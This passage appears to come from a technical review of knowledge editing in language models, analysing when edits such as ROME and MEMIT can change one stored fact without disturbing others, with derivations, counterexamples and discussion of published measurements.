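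Guyon and colleagues also report that repeatedly making small corrections to one pattern after another converges to the exact solution if the patterns are linearly independent. Repeating sequential edits has the same effect. In the earlier example, setting the values at $(1,0)$ and then $(0,1)$ to 1 left the first value at 0.25. A second round of the same two edits would bring it to 0.81, and further rounds would bring it as close to 1 as desired.

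When the edited key is near the span of the preserved keys but outside it, a lossless edit exists, but its effect on unprotected keys can vary widely. Suppose the only preserved key is $(1,0)$ and the edited key is $(1,\,0.1)$. The remainder is $r=(0,\,0.1)$, so the edit adds $\delta$ times the row $(0,10)$ to the matrix. The preserved value does not change. But the output changes by only $0.5\delta$ for a paraphrase with the key $(1,\,0.05)$, by $2\delta$ for one with the key $(1,\,0.2)$, and by $10\delta$ for an unprotected key $(0,1)$. A smaller lossless edit cannot avoid this, because the size of the weight change is at least $\lVert\delta\rVert/\lVert r\rVert$.

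### More facts than dimensions

Hu and colleagues claim that lossless editing is possible exactly when a model has no superposition. This is correct if superposition means overlap between whitened keys, as it does in their derivation, but not if it means having more features than dimensions.

For overlap, the equivalence holds provided that $C$ is computed from the keys the edit must preserve and the edit's own key. It also holds more widely than the derivation shows. The derivation starts from ROME's formula, so it proves only that ROME's update causes interference when $p$ is nonzero. But ROME minimizes the total squared disturbance of the stored values, so if any method could reduce the disturbance of the preserved values to zero, ROME would too.

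The number of facts does not determine whether a particular key lies in the span of the others. Suppose a layer stores four facts with the three-dimensional keys $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The last key lies outside the span of the rest, so an editor can change its fact losslessly, even though there are more facts than dimensions. If the layer stored only the first three facts, it would have no more facts than dimensions, but an editor could not change any of them losslessly because each key lies in the span of the other two.

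The number of keys limits how many facts can have a lossless edit. With $N$ nonzero keys in $d$ dimensions and $N>d$, at most $d-1$ keys can lie outside the span of all the others. If $d$ keys did, they would be linearly independent and span the space, so any further key would be a combination of them. Because that key is nonzero, at least one of the $d$ keys would have a nonzero coefficient in the combination. We could then solve for that one in terms of the other keys, which contradicts the assumption that it lies outside their span. So at least $N-d+1$ facts have no lossless edit. A set of 100,000 keys in a layer of width 14,336, as in Llama-3-8B, contains at least 85,665 such facts.

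If keys are random and a layer stores more facts than its keys have dimensions ($N>d$), no fact can be edited without disturbing others. Any $d$ random keys are linearly independent with probability one, so every key is a linear combination of the others. But training doesn't place keys at random, and a fact whose key uses a direction that no other key uses can still be edited without disturbing the others, however many facts the layer stores.

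### The least interference an edit can cause

When no lossless edit exists, the smallest possible interference depends on a single number, the leverage of the edited key. Let $K$ now contain the keys of all $N$ facts, including the edited one, and suppose that they span all $d$ dimensions. Define

$$H=K^{T}C^{-1}K,\qquad h_{ij}=k_i^{T}C^{-1}k_j .$$

Each entry of $H$ is the dot product of two whitened keys. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$, or $h_i$ for short, is the leverage of key $i$, a quantity that statisticians use to find data points with an unusually strong pull on a fitted line. Because $KK^{T}=C$,

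$$H^2=K^{T}C^{-1}\,(KK^{T})\,C^{-1}K=K^{T}C^{-1}K=H ,$$

so $H$ is a projection. Reading off the $i$-th diagonal entry of $H^2=H$, and using the symmetry of $H$, gives

$$h_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}h_{ij}^2=h_i .$$

The overlap coefficient is $p(k_i,k_j)=h_{ij}/h_i$. Dividing the equation by $h_i^2$ therefore yields the leverage identity:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}p(k_i,k_j)^2=\frac{1}{h_i}-1 .$$

The left side is the total squared disturbance that a ROME edit to fact $i$ causes, in units of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Since ROME minimizes this total, no other change to $W$ that gives the edited key its full new value has a smaller total. In the example with three keys, every leverage is $2/3$, and the identity gives a total of $0.5$, which matches the $0.25+0.25$ found earlier.

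Leverage is between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the key lies outside the span of the other keys. It does not measure how far the key is from that span. Both keys in the example with $(1,0)$ and $(1,\,0.1)$ have leverage 1.

A theorem about frames, which are possibly redundant sets of vectors that cover a space, extends this to groups of keys. According to *Density, Overcompleteness, and Localization of Frames. I. Theory*, the vectors left after removing a group still form a frame if and only if $\rho < 1$, where $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of the group's block of $H$. For a single key, $\rho$ is its leverage. The remaining vectors keep at least a fraction $1-\rho$ of the original lower bound on how strongly they cover any direction. So when a key's leverage is just below 1, there may be a direction that hardly any other key uses.

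ROME's sample usually does not contain the edited key, so the total squared disturbance over the sample is $1/s$, with $s=k_e^{T}C^{-1}k_e$. Adding the key to the sample would give it a leverage of $s/(1+s)$. A single MEMIT edit achieves this same fraction of the needed change, with the leverage computed among the weighted old keys. The edit therefore falls furthest short of the needed change where an exact edit would cause the most disturbance.

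The average leverage depends only on the numbers of keys and dimensions. The diagonal entries of $H$ sum to

$$\operatorname{tr}(K^{T}C^{-1}K)=\operatorname{tr}(C^{-1}KK^{T})=d ,$$

so the mean leverage is $d/N$. For an illustrative calculation, take 100,000 keys that span the 14,336 dimensions of a Llama-3-8B layer, and suppose that all of them have the same leverage. Then $h=0.143$ and the total squared disturbance is $1/h-1=5.98$. Spread over the 99,999 other keys, this corresponds to a root-mean-square overlap of

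$$\sqrt{\frac{5.98}{99{,}999}}\approx 0.0077 .$$

An edit would typically change another fact's value by less than 1% as much as it changes the target fact's value, but the squared disturbances would add up to six times the square of the target's change. With a million keys, the typical overlap would rise only to 0.0083, but the total would reach 69 times that square. Adding facts to the same layer hardly changes how much an edit disturbs each one, but the total grows because the edit disturbs many more of them.

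Assuming equal leverages gives the lowest mean total over all possible edits. The average of $1/h_i$ is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average leverage, so the mean total is at least $N/d-1$, and unequal leverages raise it above that value.

The identity also doesn't determine how an edit's total divides among the other facts. Suppose there are 14,336 mutually orthogonal keys and seven subjects share each one, for 100,352 subjects in all. Every leverage is $1/7$ and every total is 6, nearly the same as before. But an edit now changes six other subjects by the full $\delta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. A figure such as 0.0077 describes a typical fact only if the overlaps are spread evenly.

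*TANSAR* gives the corresponding result for unit-length keys without whitening. For $N$ keys in $d$ dimensions, the squared dot products of a key with all the others sum to at least $N/d-1$ on average. This minimum is 3 for 4,096 keys in 1,024 dimensions. In the paper's experiment, the average sum was 4.00 for random keys and 17.30 for keys with shared topics. Clustering directly increases crosstalk in a memory that uses unwhitened keys, but it increases ROME's average total only to the extent that it makes the leverages unequal.

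### A proposed limit on the number of edits

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that superposition puts a ceiling on how many facts an editor can change. The Locality-Generalisation Impossibility theorem considers $n$ keys of about unit length in $d$ dimensions, with $\alpha=n/d>1$. It assumes that the keys are nearly orthogonal: no two have a dot product above $c/\sqrt d$ in absolute value, and the squared dot products of any key with the others sum to at most $c^2\alpha$. The theorem states that if an edit gives one key exactly its new value, the average disturbance of the others is at least

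$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

What Guo calls "perfect generalisation" is only the requirement that the edited key return its new value. It says nothing about paraphrases.

Guo starts the proof with an update along the plain key, which disturbs every other key in proportion to its dot product with the edited one. Guo then looks for a correction that removes these disturbances without changing the edited value. The correction has $d-1$ free numbers in each row of the matrix and must satisfy $n-1$ equations, so when $n>d$ there are more equations than free numbers. Guo concludes that no exact solution exists, and that a fraction of about $1-1/\alpha$ of the keys keeps a disturbance of the original size.

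A system with more equations than unknowns can still have a solution. Here, there is no solution only if the edited key lies in the span of the others, and neither the assumptions nor the number of equations guarantees this. A lower bound on interference also requires large enough overlaps, but the assumptions only limit how large the overlaps can be.

A counterexample has one key along each of the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron, in three dimensions, and a seventh key at right angles to all of them in a fourth. The cosine between any two of the first six keys is about 0.447 in absolute value, and the theorem's assumptions hold with $c=0.9$, $n=7$ and $d=4$. According to the theorem, an edit to the seventh fact must disturb the others by at least 19% of $\delta$ on average, but an update along the seventh key does not disturb them at all.

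The leverage identity gives a correct statement close to the one Guo wanted. When $n>d$, the total squared disturbance, averaged over all the facts one might edit, is at least $n/d-1$ in units of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. In the counterexample, this bound is 0.75 and the true average is 0.86, because editing the seventh fact causes no disturbance and editing any other fact causes a total of 1. Counting keys is enough to prove that edits cause interference on average, but proving it for a particular fact requires that fact's key to lie in the span of the others.

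From the theorem Guo derives the number of edits after which the accumulated disturbance exceeds a tolerance $\tau$:

$$K^{*}=\frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the average size of an edit. For Llama-2 7B, with $d=4{,}096$, $\alpha\approx2.1$, $c\approx1.10$, $\eta\approx0.87$ and $\tau=0.1$, this gives 12.8 edits.

The formula adds the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way. But the proof assumes the edits are independent, so their variances add and the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the number of edits. With the same constants, this gives a limit of about 85. $K^*$ also depends heavily on the tolerance, which Guo set at 0.1 to match measurable forgetting. Raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.15 moves $K^*$ from 6 to 19.

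The choice of $d$ is also a problem, because 4,096 is the length of the vectors that pass between the layers of Llama-2 7B, while the keys of the matrix that ROME edits have 11,008 entries. An $\alpha$ of 2.1 corresponds to about 8,600 features. Even if each feature had its own key, all of these keys could be linearly independent in 11,008 dimensions, and interference would then be avoidable. The real number of keys may be much larger, but it does not follow from the thesis's own numbers that avoiding interference is impossible for this matrix.

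Guo also edited Llama-2 7B and measured how many of 5,000 facts from the question set TriviaQA the model retained:

| Number of edits | Retained with ROME (%) | Retained with MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| 5 | 96.2 | 97.8 |
| 10 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
| 15 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| 25 | 74.3 | 83.7 |
| 50 | 58.1 | 72.9 |

With ROME, retention falls below 90% between 10 and 15 edits, which agrees with the predicted 13. For MEMIT, which spread its changes over three layers, the prediction was three times as high, about 38 edits, but retention was already down to 83.7% after 25. In both columns, retention starts to decline within the first few edits and shows no sudden change near the predicted limit, so $K^*$ for ROME marks where this gradual decline crosses 90%.

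## How far stored facts overlap in trained models

Whether a fact has a lossless edit depends on where training has put the keys, which can only be found by measuring them. Hu and colleagues published the broadest set of measurements in August 2024. Later studies, several from 2026, cover fewer models but test how keys vary with wording, context and language.

### Overlaps among 128 facts

Hu and colleagues tested eleven models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia (a family of open research models), two of Llama 2, and GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 128 facts at random from those in CounterFact that every model completed correctly. In every layer, they recorded the key at the last token of each subject and computed the overlap coefficient $p$ for every ordered pair of facts, with $C$ estimated from Wikipedia.

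No layer of any model tested was free of overlap. Most overlap values were close to zero, in a sharp peak, and a few were very large. Kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a narrow peak and long tails, summarises this shape. It tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. Size was not the only influence, since the Llama 2 models had lower kurtosis than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models. In the last layer of the two Llama 3 models, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while the angles between the original keys did not.

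Hu and colleagues concluded that models would store facts in orthogonal directions if they had the capacity, and that they come closer to doing so as they grow. They also took the non-zero overlaps as proof that lossless editing is impossible. Their measurements do prove that a ROME edit with this $C$ would disturb the other facts. But 128 keys can easily be linearly independent in a space of 3,072 or more dimensions, and if they are, an editor who had to preserve only the other 127 facts could change any one fact losslessly. If anything rules out lossless editing, it is the much larger set of keys used to compute $C$.

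### What chance and whitening would produce

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt d$. That is 0.018 for the keys of GPT-2 Small, which have 3,072 entries, and 0.008 for those of GPT-J, which have 16,384. If keys were placed with no regard to orthogonality, the distribution of their cosines would therefore also have a sharp peak at zero, and the peak would be sharper in models whose keys have more entries.

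Whitening makes this outcome almost unavoidable. Let $x$ and $y$ be whitened keys from two independent samples of the text behind $C$, with $C$ scaled as an average. Then $\mathbb{E}[xx^{T}]=\mathbb{E}[yy^{T}]=I$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot y)^2\big]=\operatorname{tr}\big(\mathbb{E}[xx^{T}]\,\mathbb{E}[yy^{T}]\big)=d,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2=d .$$

A typical dot product is $\sqrt d$ and a typical squared length is $d$, so a typical overlap is again about $1/\sqrt d$, whatever the model has learned. Subject names are not a random sample of text, so their overlaps could be larger. The informative comparison would be between the measured spread and $1/\sqrt d$. If angles gather around 90 degrees only after whitening, that is mainly an effect of the whitening. For instance, if all keys share a large component, their original cosines are all high, and whitening shrinks that component.

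The original keys do not always overlap this much. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found an average cosine of 0.04 between different subjects without whitening. This need not contradict the earlier result, which comes from the last layer of other models. Liu and colleagues inferred that editing methods do not need $C$, and replaced it with the identity matrix in a method called RoSE. The score for unrelated facts was 63.3% with RoSE, 63.8% with a comparable method that kept $C$, and 64.3% before editing.

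The keys have an average cosine of 0.04, which the argument wrongly treats as zero. Cosines between random keys with 18,944 entries would average zero and typically have a magnitude of about 0.007. A positive average of 0.04 suggests that the keys share a small component, and an update along the plain key passes some of each edit to other keys through that component.

### Kurtosis and the strength of interference

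Hu and colleagues read higher kurtosis as weaker superposition. For overlaps $p$ with mean $\mu$, kurtosis is

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\mu)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\mu)^2\big]\big)^2} .$$

The kurtosis $\kappa$ measures how unevenly interference is spread over the pairs, but does not measure how much interference there is. For example, multiplying every overlap by ten makes every squared disturbance a hundred times as large but leaves $\kappa$ unchanged.

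Kurtosis can even rise because interference has increased. With 128 facts there are 16,256 ordered pairs. If their overlaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the kurtosis is 3 and the mean squared overlap is 0.0004. Changing 14 of the overlaps to 1 more than triples the mean squared overlap, to 0.0013, and raises the kurtosis to about 540.

In the first layer of GPT-J, 14 of the 16,256 overlaps rounded to 1.00, and the next largest was 0.13.

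### Names that end alike

Hu and colleagues listed the 20 largest overlaps in the first layer of four models. The table gives two of the pairs in both directions, followed by two values from further down each list:

| Model | Mayakovsky to Bukovsky, and back | Mac OS X 10.1 to Windows 8.1, and back | 15th-largest overlap | 20th-largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
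| GPT-2 Medium | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.86, 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.87, 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| GPT-J | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

They explained such pairs by related content, since Mayakovsky and Bukovsky are both native speakers of Russian and the other two names are operating systems. A simpler explanation is the spelling of the names. The 14 overlaps of 1.00 in GPT-J are seven pairs, each counted in both directions. One pair is the University of Washington with itself, because the sample included two facts about it. In the other six, the two names end in the same letters or digits: Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, Trabaud and Rambaud, Ulyanov and Nekrasov, "8.1" and "10.1", "Croatia" and "Independent State of Croatia", "Afghanistan" and "Kingdom of Afghanistan".

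GPT-J's design explains why those overlaps are exactly 1. Attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input in each layer, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Any two names with the same last token therefore have the same key in that layer. In GPT-2, attention acts before the MLP and mixes in some of the earlier text, which lowers the overlaps slightly. GPT-J's list also includes, further down, "Windows 2000" with "Honda S2000" and "Final Fantasy X" with "Honda CBX", which have little in common except how they end.

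Any edit to that layer that gives Mayakovsky a new value gives Bukovsky the same one. For example, Hu and colleagues note that making French the native language of one would make it the native language of the other. However, editing methods do not normally change that layer. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, where attention has already brought the rest of the name into the key. The overlaps of 1.00 are therefore a poor guide to the interference from an ordinary edit.

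Shared final tokens may also explain some of the difference between layers. Hu and colleagues suggest that early layers handle dense syntactic features, which need less superposition than the sparse semantic features of later layers. But if a key depends mainly on the last token of a name, the keys for two names overlap almost completely when the names share that token and hardly at all otherwise. This pattern alone gives a very high kurtosis. As later layers add information about the whole name, the near-complete overlaps should shrink and moderate ones should appear between subjects of the same kind. Kurtosis would then fall even if total interference had not grown.

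The lists give better evidence than kurtosis that larger models keep names more separate. The 20th-largest overlap fell from 0.61 in GPT-2 Small to 0.35 in GPT-2 Large, which shows clearer separation between moderately similar names. It fell further, to 0.07, in GPT-J, but that model also has a different architecture, so the drop may not be due to size alone. All these figures come from the first layer, and the largest model in the study had 13 billion weights.

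### From 128 facts to a full memory

Hu and colleagues showed that the shape of the distribution stabilized before the sample reached 128 facts. Because $C$ comes from Wikipedia, adding facts to the sample also would not change the overlaps already measured. The sample is therefore large enough to describe a typical pair, but someone editing the model needs to know how many facts an edit disturbs in total.

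Leaving out the University of Washington, 12 of the 16,256 overlaps in GPT-J's first layer were complete. At that rate, each of the 20,391 subjects in CounterFact would share its key with about 15 others. The estimate is rough because the 12 overlaps come from only six pairs, each counted twice. But a 128-by-128 grid of overlaps can look almost empty even if each fact has about a dozen near-duplicates in the full set.

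Small overlaps also add up. By the earlier calculation, their total over 100,000 keys can be large even when a typical overlap is below 0.01, and a sample of 128 keys captures almost none of that total.

Searching a large amount of text turns up close matches that a small sample misses. Yan and colleagues used LLaMA-2 to search about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys closest to those of CounterFact subjects after whitening, and filtered out passages about the same subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a sentence about assists that ended in "Kobe". For the American football player Emmitt Smith it was a list of baseball pitchers ending in Tom Glavine, and for the BMW Z3 it was a sentence ending in "Toyota Celica". Each match involves a similar kind of subject but has a different ending, so overlap in this search does follow meaning to some extent.

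Yan and colleagues report dot products of whitened keys of 3,899 for Jordan and 8,470 for Smith. Dividing these by the squared whitened length of the subject's own key would give overlap coefficients. If $C$ is an average over text, that squared length averages 11,008 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, so the two overlaps would be roughly 0.35 and 0.77. The estimate is crude, because the keys of rare names may be longer than average. Even so, it suggests that some unrelated passages receive a substantial part of an edit, although hardly any pair in a random sample would overlap that much.

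### Facts about the same subject

Facts about the same subject overlap the most because they share almost the same key. The strict definition of a lossless edit cannot apply to them, since editing one fact has to change the value they share. At best, the new value still produces the subject's other answers.

CounterFact averages 1.1 records per subject, so it is ill suited to studying how edits to facts about the same subject interfere. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* therefore introduced S²RKE (Same-subject Related Knowledge Editing), a test set of 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, with 3 to 13 facts per subject. The paper compared edits about one subject with the same number of edits about different subjects. It tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2, and repeated each test 30 times with different facts. ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a variant of MEMIT, all did markedly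 worse when the edits shared a subject. The results for fine-tuning, MEND and a method that edits individual neurons changed little, but these methods were less effective at editing.

To find out which edits were being damaged, the study varied only whether the first and last edits in a sequence had the same subject. When they did, the first edit scored much lower at the end, so the later edit had partly undone it. A pilot experiment on GPT-J is consistent with this. With the total number of MEMIT edits held constant, putting two or three of them on each subject lowered efficacy and paraphrase success but left the scores for neighbouring facts unchanged, so the extra damage stayed within the edited subjects.

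Editing facts together does not prevent interference between them when they share a subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports a test with two sets of false facts that were identical except for their subjects. Each fact in one set had a different subject, while all the facts in the other had the same one. Batch size made virtually no difference to MEMIT's success rate when the subjects differed, but when they were the same, the rate dropped sharply at a batch of two facts and was below 50% at ten.

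MEMIT's formula shows why. If $u$ edits share the key $k$ and need the changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_u$, the value at that key changes by

$$\frac{s}{1+us}\sum_{i=1}^{u}\delta_i,\qquad s=k^{T}C_0^{-1}k .$$

However large $s$ is, each edit gets at most $1/u$ of its own change, plus the same share of every other edit's change. With ten facts, each one gets at most a tenth of the change it needs, mixed with the same share of the nine others. Those other changes are unlikely to help. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients (the directions of steepest improvement) for different facts about one subject and found average cosines of only 0.04 to 0.08, which means the gradients are nearly perpendicular on average.

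The method in *MEMIT-Merge* instead searches for a single value that produces all the new answers, and stores only that value. When Liu and colleagues tested edited facts with instruction-style questions on S²RKE, the method raised efficacy from 50.5% to 75.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 35.9% to 75.1% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The conflict therefore came largely from how MEMIT combined the edits, since one key can return a value that serves several facts. The method needs all the edits at once, so an editor who does not know in advance which facts will change cannot use it.

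Editing one fact about a subject can also change the model's other facts about that subject, and a benchmark has to test these separately from facts that merely resemble the edit. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is such a benchmark, built from Wikidata with 311,000 entries in 25 domains. Its questions about knowledge that the edit should leave unchanged are grouped by whether they share the edit's subject, its relation (such as "was discovered in"), its object (the answer), some combination of these, or nothing. A further category covers relations with several right answers, where adding one should not erase the others. The score is how often the model's output stays the same after the edit.

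For single edits, ROME scored between 95.1% and 96.8% on the three models tested. Answers were harder to preserve when a question shared both the relation and the object with the edit than when it shared only the object, but longer questions that chained several facts were not harder than simple ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a complex question resembles the edited statement less. However, the categories describe content, and keys correspond only loosely to content. If $p$ determines the damage, a shared subject should matter far more to ROME than a shared relation or object, because the key forms before the prompt states the relation. Sorting the benchmark's questions by measured overlap as well as by category would test this directly.

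### One fact in different contexts and languages

High overlap is desirable when the keys come from different ways of asking about the same fact. Liu and colleagues compared keys for the same facts phrased as a statement, a question and an instruction, and found average cosines of 0.88 to 0.92. Yan and colleagues found that rephrasing a subject's name generally brought the overlap below 0.4. The results differ partly because rewording a prompt changes the key less than renaming the subject does.

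The choice of measure also matters, because whitening enlarges differences along directions that text rarely uses. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, changing the original wording altered the edit's contribution to the output by an average of 26.1 when the update used $C$ and 17.4 when it used the identity. Using $C$ therefore reduces interference with common keys but makes an edit more sensitive to wording.

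Translation changes a key much more. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap $p$ between the English version of a fact and its translations. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. German reached about 0.4 near layer 12, while Hindi and Urdu stayed below 0.08 in every layer. Random keys of this length would typically have an overlap of 0.008, positive or negative. The Urdu key in layer 20 is therefore almost unrelated to the English one, so an English edit there will hardly disturb or update the Urdu version of the fact.

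AlphaEdit's results roughly follow this pattern. After English edits from CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English, 89.6% in German, and between 54% and 59% in the other three languages. ROME's results do not follow the pattern. The same measure was 50.8% in English and 72.6% in German, so key overlap cannot be the only thing that determines whether an edit succeeds.

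Verma and colleagues identify another obstacle in the values. If an English edit makes the change $r_1$ and the translated fact needs the change $r_2$, the translation receives $p\,r_1$ and is left with an error of $r_2-p\,r_1$. Splitting $r_2$ into a part $\gamma r_1$ along the English change and a part $r_2^{\perp}$ at right angles to it gives

$$\frac{\lVert r_2-p\,r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}=(\gamma-p)^2+\frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2} .$$

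Only the first term depends on the overlap. In layer 20, the part at right angles was about 0.9 times as long as $r_1$ in all four languages, so most of the error would remain at any value of $p$.

Verma and colleagues confirmed that overlap alone is not enough for edits to succeed. They fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 to bring translations closer together, which raised $p$ to 0.858 for German and to between 0.517 and 0.618 for Urdu, Chinese and Hindi. ROME's success rate rose by about 13 points in Urdu and 6 in Chinese, barely changed in Hindi, and fell by 11 in German. Accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test dropped by 4 to 8 points in every language. The reported averages suggest that the results were mixed partly because the first term of the error grew. Before the fine-tuning, $p$ was below $\gamma$ in all four languages, and afterwards it was above $\gamma$ by more than it had been below.

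Different facts can also overlap too much because of where in the prompt the editor takes the key. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) compared keys from the end of the subject's name with keys from the end of the prompt, where many prompts share a word such as "is". They made 300 edits to Llama-3-8B, one at a time, adding the keys of earlier edits to $C$ to protect those edits. Efficacy was 96.8% with keys from the subject and 54.7% with keys from the last word. Without that protection, it was 79.7% with keys from the subject and 26.3% with keys from the last word. The subject's name is therefore a comparatively good place to edit, even though keys taken there cannot separate facts about the same subject.

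### Whether the keys leave any direction unused

If the preserved keys span the whole key space, the matrix $C$ has full rank and no edit is lossless for all of them. Pairwise overlaps are not enough to determine whether the keys span the space, but according to *BetaEdit*, the matrix that editors compute from sampled text typically has full rank.

The source it cites, *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), supports this by counting independent keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* adds that the condition always holds in practice because editors preserve far more keys than the minimum. A large sample does not guarantee enough independent keys, but ROME must invert $C$ to run, which gives some practical confirmation that there are enough.

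*BetaEdit* also reports a more direct test. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the sampled keys use very little, treating those directions as unused. If they were unused, the outputs for the sampled keys would not change. Over the course of 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, those outputs moved increasingly far from their original values, often farther than with MEMIT.

When the matrix of sampled keys has full rank, every edit to the layer changes its output for at least one of those keys. But most of the sampled keys come from ordinary text and do not belong to the subject of any fact. An edit could still preserve a chosen list of facts if the keys for those facts span fewer dimensions than the full set.

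The sample size alone can determine whether a lossless edit is possible. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* calculates that, for one edit at a time, MEMIT can work with one preserved key fewer than the number of entries in a key, provided that the preserved keys and the edited key are all independent. One dimension is then still free, and MEMIT's update would be lossless for the whole sample. One more independent preserved key would fill that dimension and make a lossless edit impossible. An editor can therefore always make an edit lossless for the sample by sampling fewer keys, but this protects less of what the model does.

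Even when $C$ has full rank, the keys may use some directions much more heavily than others. The eigenvalues of $C$ measure this use, and Liu, Si and colleagues describe them as highly uneven, with the smallest close to zero. An edit along a direction with a near-zero eigenvalue changes the outputs for ordinary text very little. Whether it changes any answers depends on how far the outputs can shift before those answers change.

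## When interference is too small to change an answer

A value can shift a little without changing the model's answer, because the right token only has to score higher than the others. This tolerance lets a matrix hold far more facts than its keys have dimensions. It also keeps most answers the same after an edit that disturbs the values of other facts.

### The decoding margin

Suppose that each possible answer $a$ has a vector $u_a$, and that its score is the dot product $u_a\cdot v$ with the value $v$ that the layer returns. If $a$ is the right answer, its lead over a competitor $b$ is

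$$\gamma_b=(u_a-u_b)\cdot v .$$

A fact's decoding margin is the smallest lead that the right answer's score has over any competitor's. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a set of facts as stored if every margin is positive, meaning the model ranks every right answer first. In a language model, a lead of 1 makes the right answer about 2.7 times as probable as the competitor.

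Garcia and colleagues split the margin into a signal and cross-talk. For a Kohonen memory $W=\sum_t u_tk_t^{T}$, which stores the answer vector $u_t$ of each fact under its key $k_t$, the lead of fact $i$ over competitor $b$ is

$$\gamma_{i,b}=\underbrace{(u_i-u_b)\cdot u_i\,\lVert k_i\rVert^2}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t\neq i}\big[(u_i-u_b)\cdot u_t\big]\,(k_t\cdot k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}} .$$

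Each cross-talk term is the product of an overlap between answers and an overlap between keys. For random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, each overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$, so the product is about $1/d$. The terms have random signs, so $n$ of them add up to only about $\sqrt n/d$.

In the *TANSAR* experiment with random keys, the crosstalk in a recalled value had the same length as the value. But if the 1,024 stored values were random answer vectors with 1,024 entries, the crosstalk would change the score of any one answer by about 0.03. The highest-scoring of the 1,023 wrong answers would score about 0.12, and the right answer would score about 1.

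### How many facts one matrix can hold

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that a $d\times d$ matrix can store a number of facts proportional to $d^2$, up to powers of $\log d$. Kohonen's rule achieves this capacity. The proof assumes that keys and answer vectors are random points on a sphere and that no two facts have the same answer. At most $d$ keys can be orthogonal to one another, so the higher capacity depends on letting keys overlap slightly.

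The capacity also depends on the assumption that answers are distinct. If there were only two possible answers, the choice between them would depend on $W$ only through the vector $W^{T}(u_1-u_2)$, which has $d$ entries, and the capacity would fall to the order of $d$. Real facts lie between these extremes because some of them share an answer; for example, many landmarks are in Paris.

Two papers from May 2026 determined the exact limit for random Gaussian vectors. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in a revised version of *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that, as $n$ and $d$ grow, a matrix that stores all $n$ facts almost certainly exists if $n\log n/d^2$ (using the natural logarithm) stays below $1/2$, and almost certainly does not if it stays above $1/2$. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, write the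 same threshold as $p\log p/d^2=1/2$, where $p$ is the number of facts.

The logarithm appears because the right answer must outscore every wrong answer. A single wrong answer typically scores about $\sqrt n/d$ in absolute value, but the highest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2n\log n}/d$. The right answer scores about 1, and setting the highest wrong score equal to 1 gives $d^2=2n\log n$.

To show that more facts cannot fit, Barnfield and colleagues write each comparison between a right answer $i$ and a competitor $j$ as a matrix $A_{ij}=(u_i-u_j)k_i^{T}$. A memory $W$ gets the comparison right if the sum of the entrywise products of $W$ and $A_{ij}$ is positive. If some combination of the $A_{ij}$ with positive weights equals zero, no $W$ can get all of those comparisons right. Above the threshold, such a combination almost certainly exists. Similarly, a lossless edit is impossible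 when the edited key is a linear combination of the preserved keys.

Giorlandino and colleagues reached the threshold through a simpler problem, in which every key has its own set of competing answers. They first calculated its capacity with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general, and later proved the result. They also found that limiting the matrix's rank to half of $d$ lowers the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.46, while limiting it to a quarter of $d$ lowers it to 0.31. For the original problem with shared answers, they proved that matrices of limited rank can reach these thresholds, but did not prove that they cannot exceed them.

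Kohonen's rule reaches a threshold of only $1/8$ because the scores of correct answers vary as much as those of wrong answers, and some correct answers score too low. Barnfield and colleagues reach $1/2$ by applying the rule to most of the coordinates and using the small remainder to raise the scores of facts with low margins.

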